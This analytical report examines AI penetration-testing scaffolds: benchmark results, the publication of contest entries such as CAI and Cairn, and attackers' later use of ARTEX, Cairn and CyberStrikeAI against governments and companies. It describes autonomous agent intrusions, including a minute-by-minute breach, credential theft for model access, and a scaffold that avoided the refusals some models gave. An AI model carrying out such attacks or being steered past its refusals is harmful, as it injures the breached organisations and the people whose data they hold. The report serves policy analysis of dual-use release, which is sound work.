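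In the second contest, which was hard enough to separate the entries, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five. But Palisade's harness could not work properly with external machines, so its agent could fully attempt only about 21 of the challenges. Its five solves are about 24% of those, compared with CAI's 32% of all 62. If those 21 were about as hard as the rest, the agent would have solved around 15 with a working connection, and the missing feature in Palisade's harness would explain most of CAI's lead.

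### Tests with the same model

CAI's developers later ran a more controlled comparison of five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges, using the same mid-range model and time limits (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*). They included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; Mistral Vibe, a similar tool from the French company Mistral; and GCAI, a small scaffold that a language model helped to write.

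| Scaffold | Solved, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Four in parallel, no sharing | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four in parallel, shared notes | 19 | $5,480 |

CAI had been the top AI entrant in both Palisade contests, but here it came last, behind GCAI and three general-purpose coding agents. The budgets were unequal, however, because CAI's settings capped each run at $10 and 100 turns. It issued 386 commands, while Codex issued 3,437. CAI spent slightly less per solved challenge than Codex, $104 compared with $114, and it might have done considerably better without the caps.

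Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which four scaffolds left notes for one another and solved 19 challenges. They conclude that combining different scaffolds works best. But the evidence that sharing notes helps is weak. CAI solved three of the five challenges that the paper lists as gained by sharing without reading or writing a note. The listed gains and losses also do not add up to the reported total. Chance alone could produce a difference of two, since two results flipped when the researchers ran the scaffolds side by side without sharing.

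General coding agents also did well in the larger comparison by Peng and colleagues, who ran every scaffold with the same DeepSeek model. Kimi CLI and Claude Code scored 72 and 69 with only minimal prompts, higher than most of the 13 scaffolds designed for hacking. Some specialised scaffolds did better, including LuaN1aoAgent, which scored 83, and 90 without its knowledge library. A criminal who already has a general coding agent would therefore gain little or nothing from most of these published scaffolds, but might gain a good deal from the best ones.

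In the largest test of this kind, the Chinese technology company Tencent ran its multi-agent system, Xuanwu Atuin AI, on CyberGym, a set of 1,506 real vulnerabilities from past software. For each task, the agent receives the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Tencent reports that its system solved 84.0% of the tasks with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.1, had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code.

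With so many tasks, a gap of 15.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two figures come from different companies, and Tencent gives no token counts or costs, so readers can't check whether the budgets were similar. Tencent describes its result as one attempt per task, but a single attempt could include several candidate solutions, an internal review and revisions. These are legitimate features of a scaffold, but they use more computing.

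Tencent left internet access on and told its agents not to look up known vulnerabilities. It discarded and reran 127 attempts that broke this rule. Its first result, 85.1%, relied partly on test-server feedback that the rules did not allow. When Tencent replaced that feedback with an internal reviewer, the score fell by 1.1 points, so the improper feedback does not explain the 15.3-point lead over Claude Code. Some of that lead probably comes from the scaffold. One company could test this directly by running both systems with the same token limit.

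### Whether better models need less help

Many scaffolds exist to work around weaknesses that later models no longer have. PentestGPT, for example, summarised its own history because early models could take in so little text. Deng and colleagues tested five older scaffolds on successive models and argue that the differences between scaffolds shrink as models improve. The figures below are for the 104 web challenges. The first two rows use the best of three tries, while the last two use average results. The last two rows also leave out one scaffold, which never had the highest or lowest score in the first two rows.

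| Model | Weakest older scaffold | Strongest older scaffold | Gap | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 39% | 12 points | – |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 49% | 9 points | – |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 50% | 61% | 11 points | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 51% | 60% | 9 points | 91% |

The choice among these older scaffolds never mattered very much. The gap between their scores fell only from 12 percentage points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5, and it has barely moved since. Deng and colleagues say that the gap fell by more than half, but they measure it relative to the weakest score, by which it fell from 44% to 22.5%.

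PentestGPT v2 beat the best of them by 24 points with GPT-5.2 and 31 points with Opus 4.5. The researchers designed v2 themselves, so an independent test would be useful, but it led by at least 24 points in all six combinations of model and reasoning setting that they tried. A good scaffold still helped better models, at least up to that generation.

Evidence from ordinary programming suggests that scaffolds add less. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that two coding agents with the same model but different scaffolds agreed on 85% to 93% of tasks, and that the scaffold mattered less with each generation of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the weaker models, gained 19.4 points from a change of scaffold. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, described a project in which GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 found six vulnerabilities in NGINX, a widely used web server. It said the scaffold seemed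 to matter much less than a few months earlier, when the system needed detailed instructions. But Tencent got its large gain with one of the same models, so the need for a good scaffold may depend on the task.

A scaffold also can't help when the model already solves every task. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking challenges with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, gained almost nothing from Project Naptime in 2024. A scaffold probably helps most when the model can nearly do the task on its own. As models improve, the tasks on which a scaffold helps become harder, so a contest with fixed puzzles will show a shrinking benefit even if scaffolds remain useful elsewhere. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of general-purpose assistants,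 describes the relation between a model's ability and the benefit of a scaffold as still unsettled.

Open-weight models do not always gain more from a scaffold than closed models do, but some are now good enough that the scaffold determines how they compare with their rivals. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar tested open-weight and closed models on 54 web targets. Four open-weight models together solved 52, and a group of Anthropic's closed models solved 48. Changing the scaffold alone moved the results by more than this four-target gap. The comparison left out Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, which refused the tasks, so it does not show that open-weight models have caught up with the frontier.

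### From contest puzzles to real networks

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a scaffold that does well in contests also does well on a real network. They first ran ARTEMIS on Cybench with GPT-5 and compared it with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. They then had AI agents and ten human professionals look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines, with permission. They scored each finding on its severity and technical difficulty.

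| GPT-5 with | Cybench | Live network score | Valid findings | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | 10 hours counted |
| Codex | – | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | just under 2 hours |

On Cybench the difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is about one challenge, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent. It outscored half of the ten professionals, all of whom outscored CyAgent. The researchers had expected something like this, because ARTEMIS helps the model organise a long job without giving it new knowledge of hacking, and CTF challenges are usually short.

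The running times make the size of the benefit uncertain. Codex and CyAgent stopped on their own, so keeping the model working for ten hours is part of what ARTEMIS contributes. But Codex earned 38.6 points in less than 20 minutes, and nobody tested restarting it, which an attacker could have done about 30 times in the same ten hours. Each configuration also ran only once, and the university's staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

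A scaffold can affect whether a model refuses a task. Claude Code and the hacking scaffold MAPTA both scored zero because they refused the task. ARTEMIS had no refusals, even though it used some of the same models. This difference may not show up in a CTF, since a model may be more likely to attack an obvious puzzle than a working university network.

The ranking of scaffolds can also change with the target. Cochise, one of the older scaffolds that Deng and colleagues tested, specialises in company networks that run on Windows. With GPT-5, it took over only four of 13 individual practice machines, fewer than any of the others. But on a practice network of five connected machines, it took over two, while the other older scaffolds took over one each. PentestGPT v2 later took over four.

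This is probably because agents fail differently on large targets. On the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures. On the five-machine network, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted even with better tools. Koyalwar's single web targets fit this pattern. In 46 of 54 failed runs, the agent attacked the right weakness but could not complete the attack, and it failed to find the weakness in only one.

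On the university network, finding the weakness was the harder part. ARTEMIS missed some vulnerabilities that the professionals had found, but when Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four of them, it found each one at least once. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* also found that agents were highly proficient when they had a specific target and less effective when they had less direction. A CTF challenge provides that direction, because the player knows that the system has a flaw that leads to a flag.

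Real targets may not allow repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, and targets that remember earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Rewriting the model's instructions after every failure was their best method on resettable targets, but it helps little if the first failure alerts the defender. An attacker can partly avoid this problem by practising on a copy of the software first.

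Lee and colleagues ran two existing agents with three models in five live CTFs, where the solutions were not yet public. The agents solved 6.3% of these challenges, compared with 14.4% of older ones. Some of the drop may be due to harder puzzles, but memorised answers probably raised the older score. Conde, Branquinho and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Controlled to the Wild* that current benchmarks offer only limited guidance on which agents will do best against real targets.

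Contests made up of single puzzles may therefore miss the scaffolds that would help an intruder most. A contest on a large practice network would be better at finding them, but publishing the winning code would be more dangerous.

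## How contest entries become public

CISA has named two contest entries, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, among the tools it has seen in real intrusions. Their developers chose to release both. In other contests, some organisers make publication a condition of taking part, and some publish detailed records of every team, including teams that keep their code private.

### Release under the rules

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which search software for flaws and write patches. In July 2025, a month before naming the winners, DARPA (2025) announced that the finalists' systems would become open source after the competition. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that four of the seven teams released their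 code on 8 August, the day of the results, and that the other three would follow within weeks. DARPA also promised to release the contest's challenges, software and telemetry (data recorded while the systems ran).

Under a rule like this, the organiser decides what is published, and a team that objects can only decline to enter. DARPA could accept losing some entrants because it offered $8.5 million in prizes for the final, more than 1,100 times the prize pool of Palisade's first contest. The rule probably also affected who took part. Four of the seven finalists came mainly from universities, and the runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, already contributed to open-source software. A startup whose only product is its scaffold would risk much more by publishing it.

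DARPA required the teams to use a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The initiative approves only licences that allow use for any purpose, so the teams could not have forbidden offensive use, though criminals would have ignored such a clause anyway.

DARPA defended the rule by arguing that defenders needed the tools quickly. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said that finding and patching flaws by existing methods is slow and expensive, while adversaries already use AI to amplify their attacks. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that integrated their systems into software used in critical infrastructure. DARPA's argument is stronger for a system that writes patches than for a scaffold that only breaks in. But a cyber reasoning system has to prove that a flaw is real before repairing it, and an attacker could use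 the system to find and prove flaws without patching them.

DARPA was more careful with the flaws themselves. The finalists' systems found 18 real vulnerabilities in existing software, and these went to the maintainers under responsible disclosure, which gives maintainers a chance to fix a flaw before the public learns the details.

### CAI after the Palisade contests

CAI, the highest-placed AI entry in both of Palisade's contests in March 2025, belongs to Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company. In April, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) described the system in the paper *CAI*, linked to its code and advertised its first place among the AI teams, which had earned them $750.

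The code was therefore public within weeks of the contests. It is less clear whether anyone could download it while the contests were running. The paper gives no release date, but it presents CAI as a new open-source framework, which suggests that the code came out at about the same time as the paper, after both contests. A sample session in the paper is dated 12 March, so the software existed at least two days before the first contest began.

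Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give two reasons for openness. The first is that advanced hacking AI should be available to the whole security community, not only to governments and rich companies. They object in particular to the bug bounty market, in which a few large platforms handle most programmes, small companies can rarely afford to take part, and a typical report is not assessed for almost ten days. With a free tool, a small company could look for its own weaknesses. They report that people without a security background used CAI to find bugs rated 4.3 to 7.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, at rates comparable to those of experts.

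Their second reason is transparency. They accuse AI companies of understating how well their models can hack, and say publishing test results discourages this.

Transparency is a good reason to publish scores and enough detail for others to check them. It is a weaker reason to give everyone the code, since Alias Robotics could have shared that with a few independent testers. The argument about access does require a public release, but the best evidence for it is also a reason to worry, because if a beginner can use CAI to find a serious bug in a system they have permission to test, a beginner can do the same without permission. In remarks about CyberStrikeAI carried by longform.social, David Shipley of Beauceron Security called it "irresponsible" to release such a sophisticated tool as public open source, and said that ethical hackers could use earlier tools responsibly but that the same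 does not apply to this one.

Alias Robotics kept some control over CAI. The paper describes it as free for research, so the company could still charge businesses to use it.

### Tencent's contests

Tencent Cloud held two contests, in November 2025 and April 2026, for AI agents that carry out penetration tests with little or no human help. *Tsec-Hackathon*, the official collection of contest materials, ranks the leading teams and links to the code of those that released it.

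| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 238 | 610 |
| Participants | 518 | 1,345 |
| Top 10 teams with code linked | 8 | 3 |
| Top 20 teams with code linked | 12 | 7 |

These gaps are good evidence that Tencent did not require teams to release their code. The winner of the first contest has no link, and neither do 13 of the top 20 in the second. Tencent did encourage release by offering certificates and trophies to the top 20 open-source contributors, and it describes sharing code as part of a "virtuous cycle" that begins with competition. But the list of awards ties the cash to rank alone, from 60,000 yuan for first place down to 5,000 yuan for seventh to tenth, so a team could apparently win cash without releasing its code.

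The share of top teams with public code fell from the first contest to the second. Good scaffolds may have become more valuable to sell, or some teams may not have published their code yet, since Tencent is still updating the list.

The released code is not always what ran in the contest. The developer of tinyctfer, which came fourth in the first contest, published only its core, which can only solve CTF challenges. According to the project description on ecosyste.ms' *tinyctfer*, the competition version also decided which challenges to try first, ran several at once, changed its prompts after repeated failures and switched between models. The developer called that code messy and left it out. SourcePulse's *CHYing-agent* reports that the developer of the ninth-placed entry did release the competition version, separately from later work. An attacker would get more from the second kind of release,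 because agents often lack coordination and recovery from failure on long tasks.

### Cairn

Cairn came out of the second Tencent contest, where its developers competed as Bytex. Its agents have no fixed roles and share a board of confirmed facts and ideas to pursue. Each agent reads the board, tries an idea and records what it learned. The agents are general coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so Cairn is mostly a way of coordinating software that anyone can already get.

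*Cairn*, by the developer oritera, reports that the system finished third and was the only one to solve all 54 problems. It first ran from end to end at four in the morning on the day of the contest. Tencent's ranking confirms the third place and the only perfect score, and lists the cost as 7,692 yuan, or roughly $1,100.

A perfect score on the problems did not guarantee first place. SourcePulse's *Tsec-Hackathon* explains that final scores combined the online results with a presentation in which teams defended their designs. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Cairn Ai Pentest* lists Cairn as fourth, which may have been its position before the presentations. The listing could also be wrong, since it describes an agent that picks from a set of standard hacking tools, while oritera says that Cairn had no specialised tools. Tencent's ranking is the better source for Cairn's position.

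Cairn's code came out in stages. The same listing describes an early version of the repository that advertised the contest result but was "not fully open-sourced yet", so the full release came after the contest. By 10 May, AIPowerStacks listed the project under the AGPL, an open-source licence. Later that month, SourcePulse's *Cairn* described how to install and run it. The complete code was therefore available within about two months of the contest, and probably sooner.

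The AGPL allows anyone to copy, run and change the code. People who distribute a modified version, or let others use one over a network, must offer its users the source code. A company that wants to build Cairn into a private product can avoid this obligation by buying a commercial licence from the developer, so the free version helps advertise the paid one. An attacker who runs Cairn privately does not have to share any code. The documentation tells users to test only systems they have permission to test, but a downloaded program cannot enforce this.

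Cairn spread quickly. The number of GitHub users who had bookmarked it rose from 802 on 10 May to 1,212 later that month. DEV.co's *Cairn* lists 1,900 bookmarks by late July, along with 269 forks, which are copies in other users' accounts. Bookmarks reveal little about who is using a tool or why. The forks matter more for policy because they would remain available even if the developer deleted the original.

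### Material that organisers publish

A team that keeps its code private may still reveal a lot about its method. Tencent published slides and videos in which leading teams explained their designs. It also published the complete conversation logs of every team in the second contest and an analysis of which models each team used.

Here the organiser decides what becomes public, and entrants accept this by taking part. Palisade released much less about the entries in its contests, although CAI's developers later published far more themselves.

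Logs do not include the program that produced them, so an attacker would have to work out how the scaffold chose each step. That used to take a lot of programming. But CHYing-agent's developer designed it and had Claude write most of the code, and coding agents have improved since then. With a good description and logs to test a copy against, an attacker may now be able to rebuild a scaffold in a few days. Organisers who want to keep methods private would have to protect the logs as well as the code.

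Tencent says its materials are for learning and exchange within network security, and it bans commercial use. Legitimate companies may respect the ban, but it does not stop criminals.

### Leaks

Code can also leak if an employee copies it without permission, a developer accidentally makes a private repository public, or an intruder breaks into the organiser's servers. An organiser that collects every team's code is an especially attractive target because one break-in would expose all the entries.

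There appears to be no public case of a contest entry leaking, but security companies do lose control of their files. In November 2025, someone posted to GitHub what was allegedly a huge collection of data from Knownsec, a Chinese security company. DomainTools' *It's 6’n the Mornin’ (and my Newsletter at your door!)* reports that very few people downloaded it before it was removed. An early takedown can limit the damage from a leak, but it would do little about a project like Cairn, whose developer wants people to find it.

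### Why entrants publish

Entrants have several reasons to give away software that took them hundreds of hours to build, the most obvious being reputation. Xi'an Jiaotong University publicized its team's second place out of 238 in *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon*, and Tencent links to the team's code along with other teams' code. Published code makes a ranking more convincing because other people can try the system.

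Reputation also helps attract customers and employers. Alias Robotics put CAI's contest result in the abstract of its paper, and Cairn's documentation displays its perfect score above the offer of a commercial licence. Students and hobbyists can use a public project as a work sample. Tencent says one purpose of its contests is to supply the industry with skilled people.

Researchers also publish so that others can check and build on their work, though not all do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list three hacking agents from earlier research, AutoAttacker, PentestAgent and PenHeal, as closed-source, and complain that this makes them harder to reproduce. Hobbyists have a similar expectation of openness. The developer of tinyctfer admitted to having no time to tidy the code, but felt unable to put off open-sourcing it any longer. Some developers, including CAI's, believe that security tools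 should be open as a matter of principle.

A contest strengthens some of these motives much more than others. It gives developers a ranking that customers and employers can understand, which makes their software easier to promote, but it probably does little to change their principles. Tencent's awards and its public list of code may add some social pressure, because a leading team that hasn't linked to its code stands out.

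Contests can also discourage publication, because a team that plans to enter again may not want its rivals to study its code. But one team, whose name translates roughly as "AI Squad", finished seventh in the first Tencent contest, published its code, and then won the second with a system that it also published. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that sharing code can do a team little harm when methods change so quickly between contests.

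### Whether the code would have come out anyway

DARPA paid teams in the AI Cyber Challenge to spend two years on cyber reasoning systems and required them to publish the results. Without the contest, some teams might have released parts of their work, but seven complete systems would probably not have appeared within weeks of one another.

Alias Robotics, by contrast, would very likely have published CAI without either contest, though perhaps to a smaller audience. The company had a working system before the first Palisade contest, had commercial reasons to promote it, and believed in openness.

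CyberStrikeAI would probably have become public without the contest too. Its developer, Ed1s0nZ, had other security tools on GitHub, including two that look for ways to gain access beyond what a user should have. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* dates the first entry in the project's public record of changes to 8 November 2025, the month of the first Tencent contest, in which CyberStrikeAI finished 17th. The timing suggests some connection, and the contest may have given the developer a deadline. But few servers seem to have been running the tool then. In December, the developer submitted it to a Knownsec programme that promotes open-source security tools, so the contest was not its only way to reach an audience.

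The case that the contest led to a tool's release is stronger for tinyctfer, which probably would not exist otherwise. Its developer wrote it in a hurry for the competition, and the published version only looks for flags. It is also one of the least useful of these tools to an attacker.

Cairn is the hardest case to judge, and it matters most because attackers went on to use it. The system first ran in full on the day of the contest, so the deadline probably hastened its completion. Its perfect score then gave people a reason to download it. But oritera presents Cairn as a general problem-solving engine, with penetration testing as its first application, and the commercial licence suggests plans beyond one competition. The developer might have finished and released it later in 2026 without any contest. Tencent's contest probably brought Cairn to the public sooner and made it much better known,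 and the result itself probably contributed more to this than the trophies for open-source contributors.

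## What attackers have done with published scaffolds

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using five agentic offensive frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. It had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure operators. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts at about the same time.

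The warnings are good evidence that attackers have adopted published scaffolds, but they provide much less information about the harm. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that CISA gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA also did not break the incidents down by tool, so the two tools that had competed in contests might account for most of the incidents or very few.

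### Where the five tools came from

| Tool | Origin | Contest link |
|---|---|---|
| Cairn | Developer oritera; public by May 2026 | Third in Tencent's second contest |
| CyberStrikeAI | Developer Ed1s0nZ; record of changes begins in November 2025 | 17th in Tencent's first contest |
| ARTEX | Developer Autumn-27; public since July 2026 | None known |
| HexStrike | Penetration-testing platform; attackers were using it by September 2025 | None known |
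| PentAGI | Penetration-testing platform; CISA names no developer | None known |

Any of the last three could have an unreported link to a contest. HexStrike, at least, did not originate in Tencent's contests, because The Hacker News covered attackers' use of it two months before the first contest began.

ARTEX looks like the work of someone who was already building security tools. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the GitHub account behind ARTEX also publishes ScopeSentry, a program that maps an organisation's systems, and Norma, a code library that ARTEX relies on. The Wall Street Journal has identified the account's owner as a Chinese engineer.

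ARTEX may still have an indirect link to a contest. YAC News also reports that ARTEX's documentation cited Cairn as a design reference. The dates fit, since Cairn was public about two months before ARTEX. But no other outlet or security company appears to have reported the citation, and the developer has since taken down the original project. A surviving copy might show whether the report is correct.

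If the citation is real, a contest entry influenced a tool whose developer is not known to have entered any contest. Keeping Cairn's code private might not have prevented this influence, because a developer can borrow a design from a good description. But the citation would not show that ARTEX contains any of Cairn's code, or that ARTEX would have worked less well without Cairn's example. The designs also differ, since Cairn's agents have no fixed roles, while the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes ARTEX's agents as specialised.

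### Attacks with the two contest entries

Cairn is the clearest case of a contest entry that attackers later used. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese hackers had used it to breach several universities in Asia. During those attacks, they allegedly discovered a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google saw Cairn in intrusions at companies in the US aerospace sector and described it as adept at working from a target's internet address to the operator's final objective. Both findings were public by 1 December, less than eight months after the contest.

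These intrusions also suggest that Cairn can do more than solve contest puzzles. It is less clear how much Cairn contributed to the attackers' success, since it mainly coordinates coding agents that anyone can get. The attackers breached several universities, so they may have been skilled enough to find the flaw with other tools.

There is a more detailed record of how CyberStrikeAI has been used, because Microsoft reconstructed one intrusion at an internet service provider almost minute by minute, as Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes. Within seven minutes of the first command that Microsoft recovered, the tool had examined one of the provider's servers, found what it needed to open a database and begun querying subscriber records. By 13 minutes it had planted files for remote control on three more servers. When it could not connect directly to the outside,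 it used one of the provider's own servers as a relay. It also retried failed steps with slightly different settings.

The tool did much of this work in parallel, still collecting data from the first server while it spread to the others. A single human intruder would find that hard to do. Defenders contained the attack within a few hours of the first recorded contact. Microsoft cautions that its timings exclude any earlier preparation, so the full operation may have taken much longer. A person may also have been guiding the tool.

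The intrusion depended on managing a long task, which short contest puzzles barely test. CyberStrikeAI keeps track of an overall objective, divides the work among several agents and changes its plan as results come in, so it may be more useful to an intruder than its contest rank suggests. However, its development had continued for up to a year after the contest, so the version that finished 17th may not have been capable of this attack.

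Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found CyberStrikeAI in attacks on educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the attackers used it after they had broken in, and went from exploring the network to controlling all of it. Microsoft's record also begins on a server the intruders could already reach. In both cases, the evidence covers what the tool did after the first break-in, and there is little evidence on whether it helped the attackers break in.

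Less is publicly known about attackers' use of PentAGI and HexStrike. Italy's and Switzerland's cybersecurity agencies warned of automated attacks using tools such as PentAGI, ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek Harness comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, so attackers are also using general software that a model's own developer gives away. Switzerland, one of the few countries to give a number, had confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

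### ARTEX

The best-documented attacks involve ARTEX, which has no known link to any contest. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents carry it out using whichever model the operator has connected.

ARTEX probably came out on 26 July, the date given by Censys, a company that scans the internet. The FBI also gives July, but Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. The FBI dates malicious use to at least August, so attackers had begun using ARTEX within about five weeks of its release.

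They went on to use it in several large campaigns:

| Target | Attackers | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Financially motivated | Personal information of about 67,000 people taken |
| Customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts |
| Foreign ministries and other organisations | Vapor Panda, based in China | More than 200 organisations targeted, malware planted at nine |

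Storm-0940 compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service and tried to use it to enter customers' accounts. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI first said the compromise had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 of them. A later version, reprinted in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins. In October, Microsoft had also counted attempts, although it found that the group did get into some customers' systems. Storm-0940 therefore probably entered far fewer than 2,250 accounts.

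Vapor Panda's campaign is more informative because the numbers of targets and successes are both known. The group planted malware at nine of the more than 200 organisations it targeted, or less than 5%. CrowdStrike, the security company that reported the campaign, linked all of it to ARTEX. A campaign with a low success rate can still do a lot of damage when its targets include foreign ministries on several continents.

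By late November, Microsoft had named six groups that used ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea, Storm-0940, and a criminal group, Storm-3358. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that Storm-3358 attacked financial organisations in October. The victims of ARTEX campaigns also included the European Commission and the British domain registrar 123 Reg, according to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026).

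Google's reports give some idea of how quickly adoption spread. In September, Google found that the more advanced attackers were just beginning to move from asking models questions to running agents. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on handling what it called a new paradigm of intrusions at machine speed. Just over two weeks later, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Some of the apparent growth may have come from analysts learning what to look for. The FBI has published signs that distinguish ARTEX from similar tools, so investigators may notice ARTEX more often than Cairn.

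On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which presents ARTEX as one example of a broader move towards largely automated attacks and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order requires the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) The FBI did not name the targeted agencies or announce any arrests.

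According to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026), an FBI official said that ARTEX appeared to have no connection to several incidents in November, including problems on the National Security Agency's internal network, banking disruptions at JPMorgan Chase and an outage of Microsoft Outlook.

### Cheap models and stolen access

ARTEX works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but attackers mostly chose Chinese ones. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attacker-controlled installations that analysts examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards against hacking. The installations that analysts can examine may belong to less careful attackers, so the most skilled groups could be using different models.

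Low cost matters because an agent that attacks hundreds of organisations makes a huge number of calls to its model. Some attackers avoided paying for these calls. Greig reports that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal the credentials that customers use to access AI models. The groups then used the stolen credentials to get the computing they needed to find more.

The popularity of cheap models makes a scaffold that accepts many models more important, because it lets attackers switch if they lose access to one. If attackers needed the strongest models, the companies that run those models could monitor accounts and close the ones that belonged to criminals. Being able to switch models does not show that ARTEX makes a DeepSeek model much better at hacking.

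### What withdrawal achieved

On 8 October, after reports of abuse, ARTEX's developer took the code off GitHub. In a statement dated the same day, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and said ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates.

Other people already had copies, and ARTEX's open-source licence let them share those copies. YAC News reports that ReversingLabs, a security company, examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families of modified versions. Some had new names. One public fork comes with a promise of continued maintenance, and another is an English translation. The FBI also mentions a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but doesn't identify the seller.

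Operators control ARTEX through a web page called a console. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 consoles visible from the open internet, in data collected from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the code was removed from GitHub. That is about 160 new consoles a day over the 47 days after removal, compared with about 11 a day over the 74 days between release and removal.

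Those figures overstate the number of attackers. Researchers and authorised testers run ARTEX too, and the publicity in October and November probably led many of them to try it. The total also covers almost six months, so one operator who moved between servers could appear several times. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that Censys found 1,465 computers with exposed consoles in early November, and the FBI cites a figure of more than 1,600. But these counts exclude consoles behind firewalls or on private networks, where a careful attacker would be more likely to keep one.

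The counts don't show how far ARTEX would have spread if the code had stayed on GitHub. Removing it may have deterred some people who would have downloaded it from the official page but did not trust a stranger's copy. Removal did not stop the spread, however, and the FBI still considered ARTEX widely available five weeks later.

CyberStrikeAI's withdrawal was similar. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the project in late September and discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. By then the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 bookmarks on GitHub. The Hacker News found independent forks still online after the removal. ThreatBook controlled the official version but had no practical way to recall the copies.

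ThreatBook warned that remaining forks might be unsafe, and a tampered copy of ARTEX had already appeared. In early November, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, described a ready-made ARTEX package with a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of any computer running it. People had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 running installations were visible from the internet. The alliance found no public report of anyone using the backdoor. Tampered copies may discourage some criminals, but they also endanger defenders who want to study the tool.

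Attackers had been using ARTEX for at least five weeks before its developer withdrew it, and CyberStrikeAI had been public for about a year before its withdrawal. People start copying a popular scaffold in the first days after its release, so contest organisers who worry about misuse have to decide before publication whether to withhold it.

### Faster attacks on more targets

CISA concluded that these tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a greater variety of routes into each one, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Microsoft similarly concluded that the six groups it named used ARTEX to speed up their "existing workflows".

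The most common evidence for greater speed is that some intrusions took less than three hours to go from the choice of a target to administrator-level access. Microsoft reported this about Storm-0940's attacks, and the FBI repeated it, citing Microsoft. Canadian officials described incidents with the same timing, which may or may not have been separate cases. None of these accounts includes a comparable time for the same groups working by hand, so it is impossible to calculate the speedup from the three-hour figure alone.

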